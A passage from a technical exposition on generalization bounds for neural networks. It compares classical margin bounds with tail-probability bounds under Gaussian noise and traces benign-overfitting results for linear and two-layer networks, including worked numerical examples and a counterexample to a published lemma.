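If A is diagonal, which treats all weights in a layer as equally sensitive, the factor h·ln(kh) in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues becomes h². This makes the bound looser for ordinary fully connected networks, by a factor of about 11 after taking the square root when h = 1,000 and k = 5. If A has low rank, the number of classes replaces h², and the bound grows with the width only through the norms. Yi and colleagues also treat convolutional layers, where the same weights act at many positions in an image. The structured bounds hold only for networks whose response to weight noise has the assumed structure, and other networks need the diagonal form.

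Bounds can also improve on spectral norms by keeping more information about the features at each layer. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares a bound based on the spectrum of the features with a simplified version that keeps only norms, and concludes that the full version can be exponentially sharper.

### Faster rates for separable data

All the norm-based bounds so far shrink like 1/√n. When every example has a large margin, a rate of 1/n is possible, and the perceptron algorithm shows why. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the training examples once, adding yx to w whenever w misclassifies an example. Suppose some unit vector u gives every example a margin of at least γ. Each mistake then raises u·w by at least γ. It raises ‖w‖² by at most B², because the cross term 2y(w·x) is zero or negative. After M mistakes, Mγ ≤ u·w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ B√M, so M ≤ B²/γ².

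Each example is new to the classifier at the moment it arrives, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the expected test errors of the successive classifiers. Picking one of the n classifiers at random therefore gives an expected test error of at most

B²/(γ²n).

This is the square of B/(γ√n). With B/γ = 100 and a million examples it is 1%, compared with 20% for the earlier linear bound. With 10,000 examples it equals 1, so the faster rate does not help where the slower bound was already vacuous. The faster rate also requires every example to have a margin of at least γ, whereas the classical bound allows some exceptions and accounts for them.

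The same reasoning extends to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random initial values during training. Such a network's output is almost linear in its weights, and the gradient of the output at the initial weights takes the place of x. Gradient methods can then reach an error of order 1/(nγ²), up to logarithms, where γ is the margin attainable with these fixed gradient features. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats deep networks with smooth activation functions trained by gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent. Its proof uses a covering argument over pairs of inputs to bound one error term by about √(d·k·ln²h/h), which goes to zero as the width h grows.

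A bound with a better rate in n can still be worse, because it depends on a different margin. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a regularised two-layer network needs a number of examples proportional to d, and prove that the kernel method built on the fixed gradient features fails until n is of order d². The features at the random starting point spread over all d coordinates, so the kernel classifier cannot concentrate on the two that matter. A network that changes its features during training can concentrate on those two, and its normalised margin does not shrink when the input has more noise coordinates.

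## The tail-probability bound for inputs with Gaussian noise

The classical proofs cover every set of weights that training might produce, because the weights depend on the training data. When we know how the inputs are generated, we can instead train the classifier, fix its weights, and then draw a fresh input x = yμ + ξ. The noise ξ is independent of the weights, so we need only the probability that it outweighs the signal.

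### Linear classifiers

Let w be the weight vector of a trained linear classifier and y the correct label of the fresh input. Since y² = 1, the margin is

y·(w·x) = w·μ + y·(w·ξ).

The term w·μ is the expected margin, and it is the same for both classes. If the coordinates of ξ are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then w·ξ is a sum of independent normal variables with variances σ²wᵢ². It is therefore normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖, and because its distribution is symmetric, multiplying it by y changes nothing. The classifier errs when this noise falls below −w·μ, so

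error on correct labels = Φ(−w·μ/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is an equality, and the training set enters it only through w.

The ratio w·μ/‖w‖ equals ‖μ‖·cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and μ. In the earlier example with ‖μ‖ = 3 and σ = 1, a weight vector along μ misclassifies 0.13% of inputs. At 60° to μ, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the error rate rises to 6.7%. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so its error rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

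If the Gaussian noise has covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of w·ξ is √(wᵀΣw) instead of σ‖w‖, and the error formula changes accordingly. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, use noise that has no component along the signal. If w = a·v + z, where v is the unit vector along μ and z is perpendicular to it, the error is Φ(−a‖μ‖/(σ‖z‖)), which goes to zero as z shrinks for fixed a > 0. With noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, no classifier can have an error below Φ(−‖μ‖/σ).

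To get the exponential form, take any s > 0. Markov's inequality gives

P(w·ξ ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−st)·E[exp(−s·(w·ξ))].

For Gaussian noise the expectation is exp(s²σ²‖w‖²/2). The bound is smallest at s = t/(σ²‖w‖²), where it equals exp(−t²/(2σ²‖w‖²)). Setting t = w·μ gives exp(−m²/2), where m = w·μ/(σ‖w‖).

The derivation uses the normal distribution only to bound the expectation. For independent coordinates, the expectation is a product with one factor per coordinate, so it is enough that each factor is no larger than for a normal variable. Sub-Gaussian coordinates have this property by definition, up to a change of scale. This is how Chatterji and Long obtain their bound for linear classifiers, exp(−c·(w·μ)²/‖w‖²), where the scale of the noise is fixed at 1 and c absorbs the remaining constants. Their lemma omits the condition w·μ ≥ 0 but needs it, since a weight vector along −μ misclassifies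 almost every input. Their next lemma shows that w·μ is positive with high probability for the maximum-margin classifier.

The model also covers inputs with no Gaussian component. In one simulation, every attribute is +1 or −1. Each of the first 100 attributes matches the correct label y with probability 0.7, and the others are fair coin flips. An unweighted majority vote of the first 100 attributes has w·μ = 40 and ‖w‖ = 10, because each of them has mean 0.4y. A variable with two possible values that are 2 apart has sub-Gaussian scale 1, so the bound on the error probability is exp(−40²/200) = exp(−8), about 0.03%. The exact binomial calculation gives about 0.002%, counting ties as errors.

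### Flipped labels

These formulas measure errors against correct labels. If some recorded labels are wrong, a coupling argument accounts for them. Chatterji and Long's adversary can move the clean distribution by a total variation distance of at most η. We can therefore draw a clean example and a corrupted example jointly so that they differ with probability at most η. Here, the two examples have the same x and can differ only in the label.

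Now suppose that a prediction disagrees with the recorded label. Either the recorded label is wrong, which has probability at most η, or the prediction disagrees with the correct label. Hence

test error ≤ η + error on correct labels.

If the label flips are independent of the inputs, the exact error is η + (1 − 2η)e, where e is the error on correct labels. This is less than η + e because some flips make wrong predictions count as correct. With η = 5% and e = 0.13%, the error is 5.12% instead of 5.13%. If an adversary flips only labels that the classifier predicts correctly, the error is exactly η + e. This argument doesn't use linearity, so it also works for networks.

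### Gaussian concentration

The output of a network is not a sum of independent terms, so the product argument fails. Gaussian concentration replaces it. If g is a function with Lipschitz constant L and ξ has independent normal coordinates with standard deviation σ, then for every t ≥ 0

P(g(ξ) ≤ E[g(ξ)] − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

For g(ξ) = w·ξ, where L = ‖w‖, this is exactly the exponential bound above. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions d, even though the noise vector has length about σ√d and the Lipschitz property alone would let the output move by Lσ√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 100Lσ, yet the probability of falling more than 5Lσ below the average is at most exp(−12.5), about four in a million.

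Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, use a version of this fact whose proof also handles other kinds of noise. It starts from the log-Sobolev inequality. A noise distribution satisfies this inequality with constant K if every smooth function h obeys

E[h²·ln h²] − E[h²]·ln E[h²] ≤ 2K·E[‖∇h‖²].

The left side measures how unevenly h² spreads over the noise distribution, and the right side measures how steeply h varies. A single normal variable satisfies the inequality with K = σ². If independent coordinates each satisfy it with constant K, the whole vector does too, with the same K, so the constant does not depend on the dimension.

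The rest of the proof, known as Herbst's argument, applies the inequality to h = exp(s·g/2). Let H(s) = E[exp(s·g)]. The gradient of h has length at most (sL/2)·h, so the right side is at most K·s²L²·H(s)/2. The left side is s·H′(s) − H(s)·ln H(s). Dividing both by s²·H(s) turns the inequality into

d/ds [ln H(s)/s] ≤ K·L²/2.

Since (ln H(s))/s tends to E[g] as s goes to 0, integrating from 0 gives ln H(s) ≤ s·E[g] + K·L²s²/2. The right-hand side is the value of ln H(s) for a normal variable with mean E[g] and variance K·L². Markov's inequality then gives the upper tail bound as in the linear case, and the same argument applied to −g gives the lower one.

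### Two-layer networks

To use concentration, we need the Lipschitz constant of the network. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei and colleagues study f(x) = Σ aⱼ·φ(wⱼ·x) with h neurons, where the output weights aⱼ are fixed at +1/√h or −1/√h and φ is a smoothed leaky ReLU. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. Its own Lipschitz constant is 1, so

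|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Σ |aⱼ|·|wⱼ·(x − x′)| ≤ ‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖x − x′‖.

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the squares of the aⱼ sum to 1. So L is at most the spectral norm of the first layer. Combining this with concentration and the coupling step, Frei and colleagues state that whenever the average of y·f(x) over correctly labelled inputs is non-negative,

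test error ≤ η + 2·exp(−cλ·(E[y·f(x)]/‖W‖_F)²),

where λ describes the noise and c is a universal constant. The factor of 2 is there because they use an inequality for deviations in both directions, although only downward deviations cause errors. The proof delivers the spectral norm. They then replace it with the larger Frobenius norm, whose growth they can control during training.

Xu and Gu use a different upper bound on L for the same kind of network, the sum of the lengths of the wⱼ divided by √h. This never exceeds the Frobenius norm, but it can be larger or smaller than the spectral norm. If only one of 100 neurons has non-zero weights, and its weight vector has length 1, their bound is 0.1, which is the true Lipschitz constant, while the spectral norm is 1. If the 100 weight vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, their bound is 10 and the spectral norm is still 1.

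### Noise that is not Gaussian

The parameter λ in the bound measures how strongly log-concave the noise is. Noise is λ-strongly log-concave if its density is exp(−U), where U curves upward at least as fast as λ‖ξ‖²/2 in every direction. Gaussian noise has U = ‖ξ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so λ = 1/σ². Bakry and Émery proved that λ-strongly log-concave noise satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with K = 1/λ. Herbst's argument then applies with 1/√λ in place of σ.

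Sub-Gaussian coordinates were enough for linear classifiers, but they are not enough here. Let each of the d coordinates of ξ be a fair coin flip, +1 or −1, and let g(ξ) be the distance from ξ to the nearest ±1 vector whose coordinates sum to zero or less. Because g is a distance to a set, it has Lipschitz constant 1. If the coordinates of ξ sum to k > 0, the nearest such vector differs from ξ by 2 in each of k/2 coordinates, so g(ξ) = √(2k). With d = 10,000, the sum has a standard deviation of 100, so g is 0 about half the time and above 14 about 16% of the time, although the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1. Typical values of g grow like the fourth root of d, so no bound without d in it can hold.

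Xu and Gu assume only that the noise satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, and do not require independent coordinates. They write that this covers the models of Chatterji and Long and of Frei and colleagues. The assumption excludes coin-flip noise. A function can be constant near each value the noise can take but differ between those values. Its gradient is then zero wherever the noise can land, so the right side of the inequality is zero while the left side is positive.

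### One class at a time

Concentration applies to a function of the noise alone, but the label is also random, and switching it changes the signal from μ to −μ. This doesn't matter for a linear classifier, which has the same expected margin on both classes. A network's expected margins can differ between classes, in which case their average can be misleading.

Let φ be the leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on negative inputs, let u be the coordinate of x along the signal direction, and let f(x) = φ(u) + 0.5·φ(−u) be a network with two neurons. The output is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 at u = 1 and −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 at u = −1. It is positive on both sides of u = 0, so the network predicts +1 for essentially every input and gets every example of the class −1 wrong. Yet its average margin at these two points is positive, at (0.95 − 0.4)/2 = 0.275.

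Suppose that ‖μ‖ = 20σ. The class averages of the margin are 19σ and −8σ, and their mean is 5.5σ. The Lipschitz constant is 0.95, so m = 5.5/0.95 ≈ 5.8 and exp(−m²/2) is about 5·10⁻⁸, but the true error is 50%. A smaller constant in the exponent does not help, because the supposed bound still goes to zero as ‖μ‖/σ grows.

The lemma of Frei and colleagues uses this pooled average. Its proof, in the appendix, shows that f is Lipschitz in x and then treats y·f(x) as a Lipschitz function of strongly log-concave noise, centred on its average over both classes. That step overlooks the jump of 2μ between the classes, which can change the output by as much as 2L‖μ‖. As stated, for arbitrary weights, the lemma is therefore false, and the two-neuron network is a counterexample. (Smoothing the activation near zero, as they do, changes the outputs by a small constant and makes no difference when the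 signal is long.)

The repair is simple. Define the two class averages

M₊ = E[f(μ + ξ)] and M₋ = E[−f(−μ + ξ)],

and let M be the smaller one. For each fixed y, the function that sends ξ to y·f(yμ + ξ) is Lipschitz with the same constant L. If M ≥ 0, concentration bounds the error in each class separately, and averaging the two gives

test error ≤ η + exp(−m²/2), with m = M/(L·σ).

The factor of 2 disappears because we only need the lower tail. If one class average is negative, the inequality gives no useful bound for that class, as it should.

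The theorem that Frei and colleagues derive from the lemma probably still holds after this repair. Their analysis of training starts from a lower bound on how much the margin grows at each test point, and we can average this bound over one class instead of both. Xu and Gu fix y when they prove the Lipschitz property, but they also write the final inequality with the average over both classes. Their lower bound on the trained network's output holds for a fresh input of either class, so it provides the two class averages that the argument requires.

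Karhadkar and colleagues treat the two classes separately. For a two-layer leaky ReLU network, they compute f(v) and −f(−v), where v is again the unit vector along the signal, and take the smaller value as the network's alignment with the signal. This alignment is −0.4 for the two-neuron network above, so no guarantee follows. They then compare the output at yμ + ξ with the noiseless output at yμ, rather than with the average output. With h neurons and output weights of ±1, these outputs differ by at most √h·‖Zξ‖, where the rows of Z are the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to the signal. The length of Zξ is typically σ‖Z‖_F, so the Frobenius norm appears in their condition. Concentration around the average avoids the Frobenius norm because the fluctuations depend on the spectral norm.

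In some cases the pooled average is good enough. If f(−x) = −f(x) for every x and the noise is symmetric, the two class averages are equal. Another case is a two-layer leaky ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions on sufficiently near-orthogonal training data. Frei and colleagues show that its predictions agree everywhere with those of some linear classifier z. The two therefore have the same error, which for isotropic Gaussian noise is exactly Φ(−z·μ/(σ‖z‖)).

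When each class has several clusters, even the average margin on each class is too coarse, and we need the average on every cluster. Frei and colleagues impose a condition on each cluster's average margin in their linear bound for such data. Class averages are also too coarse for the XOR data, where a linear classifier along μ₁ has a positive expected margin at μ₁ and a negative one at −μ₁.

The four-neuron network described earlier does better. Let v₁ and v₂ be the unit vectors along the two signals, let both signals have length 5, let σ = 1, and let f(x) = |v₁·x| − |v₂·x|. The expected margin at each of the four centres is 5 minus the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, or 5 − 0.80 = 4.20. The gradient has length √2, so m = 2.97 and the bound is 1.2%. The actual error is about 0.04%, which we can compute exactly because the condition |v₁·x| < |v₂·x| involves only two independent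 normal variables.

### Deeper networks

Nothing in the concentration step depends on the number of layers. For a ReLU network with k layers, L is at most the product of the spectral norms, and so

test error ≤ η + exp(−½·(M/(σ·‖W₁‖·…·‖Wₖ‖))²).

Overestimating L weakens this bound more than the classical one, because L is squared in the exponent. The XOR network has four ReLU neurons in its first layer, with spectral norm √2, and output weights (1, 1, −1, −1) with norm 2. The product of these norms is 2√2, twice the true L, so using it halves m to 1.49 and raises the bound from 1.2% to 33%. If the product overestimates L by a factor of 100, as in the idealised five-layer network discussed earlier, a bound of exp(−50) becomes exp(−0.005), which is no better than guessing. In the classical bound, the same overestimate multiplies the second term by 100, which 10,000 times as many examples can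 offset. In the tail-probability bound, more data can offset it only by increasing the expected margin.

*Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the product by keeping the Lipschitz constant L of the whole network in the denominator. Its bound for deep ReLU networks is η + exp(−(λ/4)·(E[y·f(x)]/L)²). As in the two-layer lemma, the pooled average E[y·f(x)] has to be replaced by the smaller class average. To show how L might grow with depth, the paper quotes a limit of order (2·ln h)^(k−1) for networks with k layers of width h. For five layers of width 1,000 that is about 36,000, and the expected margin has to outgrow it.

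Zhu and colleagues need lazy training, the regime described earlier in which a very wide network is nearly linear in its weights, only to show that the expected margin is large after training. The concentration inequality holds for any weights at any stage of training. Practitioners usually train networks outside the lazy regime, and Zhu and colleagues consider it difficult to extend the training part to that case.

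### Comparing the two bounds

Both bounds contain the Lipschitz constant L, or a product of norms that bounds it from above, divided by a margin. In the classical bound, this quantity measures the richness of a function class, because networks with larger weights can match more patterns of random signs on the training inputs. In the tail-probability bound, it measures how much the network can amplify noise, because a disturbance in the input changes the output by at most L times as much.

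The two bounds also depend differently on the scale of the input. The classical bound contains the length of the whole input, B = √(‖μ‖² + σ²d), which is about σ√d when noise dominates. The factor √d arises because the proof allows w to point in whatever direction the noise of the training examples adds up. The tail-probability bound contains only σ, because the weights do not depend on the noise in a fresh input, and the noise along any fixed direction has standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension d.

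Margins also differ between training and fresh examples, because a training margin includes the effect of fitting the noise in that example. One classifier that shows this is w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels, which is close to the maximum-margin classifier when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and have similar lengths. On a training example, the margin of w contains the term ‖xᵢ‖², which is about σ²d, while on a fresh example the margin averages about n‖μ‖². The table gives typical values for n = 100, d = 10,000, σ = 1 and no flipped labels. The last column is the term 2RB/(γ√n) from the linear case, with the average training margin used for γ. This understates the term, because some examples have smaller margins.

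| ‖μ‖ | Training margin / ‖w‖ | Expected margin / ‖w‖ | True error | Tail-probability bound | Classical margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.86 | 19% | 69% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 3.1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 6.0 | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 |

Neither bound is useful for the shortest signal. As the signal grows, the tail-probability bound falls with the true error, while the classical term stays above 1 because the training margin consists mostly of fitted noise and hardly changes. Chatterji and Long point out that distribution-free bounds based on dimension are also vacuous when d exceeds n, since a linear classifier can then produce any labelling of the training inputs (unless they are linearly dependent).

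Even with a large training margin, the classical and exponential terms would shrink at different rates. Doubling the margin halves the classical term but raises the exponential term to the fourth power, so that it falls, for example, from 13.5% at m = 2 to 0.03% at m = 4. Chatterji and Long, in *Finite-sample Analysis*, and Frei and colleagues, in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, both remark that the test error in their settings approaches the noise rate faster than standard margin bounds would allow.

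The faster rate depends on the noise model. Suppose w lies along a single coordinate and the noise there has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off like exp(−√2·|ξ|/σ). At m = 6 the error is about 10⁻⁴, whereas the Gaussian bound is about 10⁻⁸. The classical bound holds for both kinds of noise, provided the inputs have bounded length. With real images, nobody knows which part of an input is signal and which is noise, and a wrong assumption about the tails can matter more than any constant in the theorem.

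The expected margin cannot be determined from the training set, but it can be estimated from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The average margin of 100 such examples from one class falls more than 0.3·Lσ above the true class average with probability at most exp(−4.5), or 1.1%. If the averages for both classes are at least 6·Lσ, we can be about 98% confident that M is at least 5.7·Lσ, and the error on correct labels is then below 10⁻⁷. Finding no errors among the same 200 examples would only show that the error is below about 2%. The margin estimate gives a much tighter bound because it uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian, along with values for L and σ. Without fresh examples, the only way to bound the expected margin is to analyse the training procedure.

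## What training guarantees about the expected margin

The simplest training procedure to analyse multiplies each training input by its recorded label and averages the results:

w = (1/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ.

This averaging classifier is, up to scale, the sum we used to compare the two bounds. We start with its expected margin because gradient descent on near-orthogonal data produces classifiers that resemble it.

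### Signal part and noise part

A training example with a correct label contributes μ plus noise to the sum, and an example with a flipped label contributes −μ plus noise. If a fraction η of the training labels are wrong, then

w = (1 − 2η)·μ + ζ, where ζ = (1/n)·Σ yᵢξᵢ.

The signal part (1 − 2η)·μ keeps its length as n grows. The noise part ζ has independent coordinates with standard deviation σ/√n, so its length is about σ√(d/n). The expected margin μ·w is about (1 − 2η)‖μ‖², because ζ contributes only a fluctuation of order σ‖μ‖/√n. Dividing by σ‖w‖ and squaring gives

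m² ≈ (1 − 2η)²‖μ‖⁴ / ( σ²·[(1 − 2η)²‖μ‖² + σ²d/n] ).

With few flipped labels and more than about σ²d/‖μ‖² examples, the signal part is longer than the noise part, and m is close to its maximum, ‖μ‖/σ. With fewer examples, the noise part dominates, and m² is about (1 − 2η)²·n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). The quantity n‖μ‖⁴/d appears in most of the theorems below.

Let d = 10,000, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 6 and n = 100, with ten flipped labels. The signal part has length 4.8 and the noise part about 10, so m is 2.6 and the classifier errs on 0.47% of fresh inputs with correct labels. It also fits all ten wrong labels. For a flipped example k, the margin times n is roughly

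‖ξₖ‖² − n(1 − 2η)‖μ‖² = 10,000 − 2,880 = 7,120,

with a standard deviation of about 1,100. The large positive term arises because ζ contains a copy of ξₖ. A fresh input has no copy of its noise in ζ, so the part of w that fits the wrong labels does little harm.

With 400 examples and 40 flipped labels, the signal term grows to 11,520 and outweighs the 10,000. The averaging classifier then fits only about 30% of the wrong labels, while its error on correct labels falls to about 0.002%. For σ = 1, fitting wrong labels and still predicting well therefore requires roughly

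n‖μ‖² ≪ d ≪ n‖μ‖⁴.

Frei and colleagues use a calculation of this kind in their paper on KKT conditions to explain why benign overfitting is a high-dimensional effect.

### Keeping the losses balanced

Gradient descent does not weight all examples equally. On the exponential loss exp(−margin), each step adds to w a multiple of

Σ exp(−qᵢ)·yᵢxᵢ,

where qᵢ is the current margin of example i. Starting from zero, w is always a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with positive weights, and the weight of an example is its loss accumulated over training. Flipped examples could cause trouble here. If they kept much larger losses than the others, they would dominate the sum and turn w away from μ.

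Chatterji and Long prove that this doesn't happen when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Suppose first that the inputs are exactly orthogonal and have equal lengths. A step then changes the margin of example i only through its own term, so all the losses start equal and fall at the same rate. For nearly orthogonal inputs, let c be a constant such that every squared length lies between d/c and cd. Let A be the ratio of the losses of two examples, and let ℓ be the loss in the denominator. After a step of size α, the new ratio is at most A times

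exp(−(αdℓ/c)·(A − c²)) · exp(2αc·(‖μ‖² + √(d·ln(n/δ)))·(sum of all losses)).

The first factor is each example's effect on itself, which lowers the ratio once A exceeds c². The second is interference from the other examples.

The proof is by induction on the training steps. If no ratio has exceeded 4c² so far, the sum of all losses is at most 4c²nℓ. When the ratio A is above 2c², the first exponent is at least αcdℓ in size, and the second is at most 8αc³·n·(‖μ‖² + √(d·ln(n/δ)))·ℓ. The first is larger if d is much larger than both n‖μ‖² and n²·ln(n/δ), and A then cannot grow. When A is below 2c², a small enough step cannot raise it above 4c². So the ratio stays below 4c² at every step.

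The second requirement, d ≫ n²·ln(n/δ), is stronger than the averaging classifier needs. In the averaging classifier, the inner products of ξₖ with the other noise vectors have random signs and add up to about σ²√(nd), which is much smaller than σ²d when d ≫ n. In gradient descent the weights depend on the data, so the proof allows for the worst case, in which all n inner products, each of order σ²√d, have the same sign.

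When the losses are balanced, the expected margin can be tracked through μ·w. Each training step changes μ·w by α times a sum over the examples, where each clean example adds at least ‖μ‖²/2 times its loss and each flipped example subtracts at most 3‖μ‖²/2 times its loss. If flipped examples account for at most an eighth of the total loss, μ·w grows by at least α‖μ‖²/4 times the total loss. The loss-ratio bound guarantees that condition when the noise rate is below a small constant.

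Chatterji and Long bound ‖w‖ with the triangle inequality. Each yᵢxᵢ has length at most √(cd), so each step increases ‖w‖ by at most α√(cd) times the total loss. Dividing the growth rate of μ·w by that of ‖w‖ shows that μ·w/‖w‖ is at least ‖μ‖²/√d, up to a constant, which gives the error bound η + exp(−c′‖μ‖⁴/d). The exponent lacks the factor n. In the example above, ‖μ‖⁴/d is 0.13, which is too small for a useful bound, while n‖μ‖⁴/d is 13.

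### The theorem for two-layer networks

In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei and colleagues extend this argument to the two-layer network with h neurons described earlier and recover the missing factor n. The network's activation φ is a smoothed leaky ReLU whose slope always lies between some β > 0 and 1.

In a linear model the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is x itself. For this network, the inner product of the gradients at two inputs x and x′ is ρ·(x·x′), where

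ρ = (1/h)·Σ φ′(wⱼ·x)·φ′(wⱼ·x′)

lies between β² and 1. Nearly orthogonal inputs therefore have nearly orthogonal gradients, whatever the weights and however many neurons there are. The loss-ratio argument goes through with a larger constant, 16c²/β². Frei and colleagues use the logistic loss, so the quantity that has to stay balanced is its slope, 1/(1 + exp(qᵢ)). This is between half of exp(−qᵢ) and exp(−qᵢ) once the margin is positive, and they show that every training margin is positive after the first step.

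The factor n comes from a better bound on the weight norm. The squared length of a sum of nearly orthogonal vectors is close to the sum of their squared lengths. For 100 orthogonal vectors of equal length, the triangle inequality allows a sum 100 times as long as one vector, but the true factor is 10. With balanced losses, this saves a factor of √n in the norm and gives

(expected margin)/‖W‖_F ≥ β²‖μ‖²√n/(C√d).

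The theorem fixes the noise scale at 1 and makes six assumptions, in which C is a large constant that depends on the activation and the shape of the noise:

- A1: the number of examples n is at least C·ln(1/δ).
- A2: the dimension d is at least C times the larger of n‖μ‖² and n²·ln(n/δ).
- A3: the squared signal length ‖μ‖² is at least C·ln(n/δ), so that no training example has noise along μ comparable to the signal.
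- A4: the noise rate η is at most 1/C.
- A5: the step size is at most of order 1/d², and smaller still for a narrow network with a sharply bending activation.
- A6: the initial weights are random and so small that their typical total norm is no larger than the step size.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, gradient descent run for long enough brings the training loss as close to zero as we like. The network fits every training label, wrong ones included, and

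test error ≤ η + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The proof obtains this result by substituting the lower bound on the expected margin into the tail-probability bound. The number of training steps needed to reach loss ε is of order 1/(‖μ‖²ε²) divided by the step size.

Assumption A2 keeps the noise part of w longer than the signal part and sets a minimum signal strength. Since n can be at most about √d, the exponent n‖μ‖⁴/d is large only if ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/8). Assumption A6 takes the network out of the lazy regime. Frei and colleagues show that the first training step alone moves the weights by at least β‖μ‖/C times their initial norm.

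One step of the proof is incomplete. The margin at a fresh input x grows by a weighted sum of terms ρᵢ·(yᵢxᵢ·yx). Frei and colleagues average these terms over x using only the facts that ρᵢ lies between β² and 1 and that the average of yᵢxᵢ·yx is close to ‖μ‖² when example i is clean. But ρᵢ also depends on x. The inner product has a standard deviation of about √d, so it is often negative when ‖μ‖² is below √d. If ρᵢ were larger on those inputs, the average of the product could be negative. The step is sound when ‖μ‖² is well above √d. For weaker signals, the proof also has to show that ρᵢ and the inner product are nearly unrelated. This is plausible because, with many training examples, no single one has much influence on a neuron's weights.

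### Stationary points of the margin problem

The paper on KKT conditions avoids this difficulty by looking only at where training ends up. As we saw, gradient descent drives a homogeneous network towards stationary points of the margin problem. On near-orthogonal data, a two-layer leaky ReLU network at such a point makes the same predictions as a linear classifier z. Frei and colleagues also show that z = Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the coefficients sᵢ are positive and of similar size.

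The linear case shows why the coefficients are similar. Let all inputs have length B, and suppose that n times the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| is at most B²/K for some K > 2. The KKT conditions say that w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and with λᵢ = 0 unless example i has a margin of exactly 1. Take the example with the largest coefficient, λmax. Its margin is at least λmax·B²·(1 − 1/K), and it must equal 1, so

λmax ≤ 1/(B²(1 − 1/K)).

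Each of the other examples also has a margin of at least 1, and the rest of the training set contributes at most λmax·B²/K to it. The example's own term must supply the remainder, so λᵢB² ≥ 1 − 1/(K − 1). The largest and smallest coefficients therefore differ by a factor of at most K/(K − 2), or 1.25 for K = 10. Every coefficient is positive, so every example lies exactly on the margin.

In a two-layer leaky ReLU network trained on near-orthogonal data, the KKT conditions make every neuron with a positive output weight respond positively to training inputs xᵢ with yᵢ = +1 and negatively to those with yᵢ = −1. These neurons therefore have the same activation slope on each training input, and so share a weight vector v. The neurons with negative output weights respond with the opposite signs and share another weight vector u. The output is thus a positive multiple of φ(v·x) − φ(u·x). Since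 the leaky ReLU φ is increasing, the output is positive exactly when v·x > u·x, so the decision boundary is linear, with z proportional to v − u.

With leaky slope β, the coefficients of z can differ by a factor of up to about τ = 1/β², which limits how many wrong labels the result can tolerate. If flipped examples had coefficients τ times those of clean ones, the signal part of z would be proportional to (1 − η) − τη, which is positive only when the noise rate η is below 1/(1 + τ). Frei and colleagues allow noise rates up to 0.49 for the linear maximum-margin classifier and up to 0.49β² for the network, which is about 0.5% at β = 0.1.

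They apply the result to data with several clusters. Each of k clusters has its own mean μ_q and its own label, and the means are nearly orthogonal to each other. If the means are long enough and d is at least of order n² log n and n·max‖μ_q‖², the error is at most

η + exp(−n·min‖μ_q‖⁴/(C′k²d)).

We can explain the factor k² using the averaging classifier. Only about n/k examples come from each cluster, so the signal part of w along μ_q is 1/k as long as before, and m² falls by a factor of k². Frei and colleagues state that a small modification of the proof covers the original model, which has two opposite clusters.

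Their analysis holds for any number of neurons and any initial weights, but it covers only the limiting direction of gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent for vanishingly small steps. The 2022 theorem covers every step of training and lets an adversary choose the flips, but it requires a smooth activation and a noise rate below an unspecified constant.

The conditions are far from necessary. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and n = 100, the largest of the roughly 5,000 inner products is about 3.9√d. The linear result requires K ≥ 3, so d must be above a million. The network result requires K ≥ 3/β³, so d must be above a trillion when β = 0.1. Yet in the earlier example, the averaging classifier fitted all the wrong labels with d = 10,000.

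Frei and colleagues also treat inputs without a fixed signal vector. Here the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate of x, which has variance dᵃ with a between 1/2 and 1, while every other coordinate has variance 1. The error is at most η plus a term of order d^(1/2 − a), up to logarithms. For a = 3/4 this term is d^(−1/4), or 0.1 at d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. It shrinks only as a power of d because some inputs have a first coordinate close to zero, and a little noise is enough to change their predicted label.

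### XOR clusters and delayed generalisation

On the XOR data, every linear classifier is wrong half the time when measured against the correct labels, so a network that behaved like the averaging classifier would fail. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network behaves this way early in training and later stops doing so. They set σ = 1 and assume that ‖μ‖² is at least of order n^0.51·√d and that d is at least of order n²‖μ‖², which together require d to be at least of order n⁵. They also assume that the noise rate is below a small constant and that the number of neurons grows slowly with n.

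With high probability, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, after a single step. At that point its error on correct labels is still close to 50%. Between roughly n^0.01 and √n steps it continues to fit every training label, but the error on correct labels is at most

exp(−c·n^0.99·‖μ‖⁴/d),

which is below exp(−c·n²) under the assumptions. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

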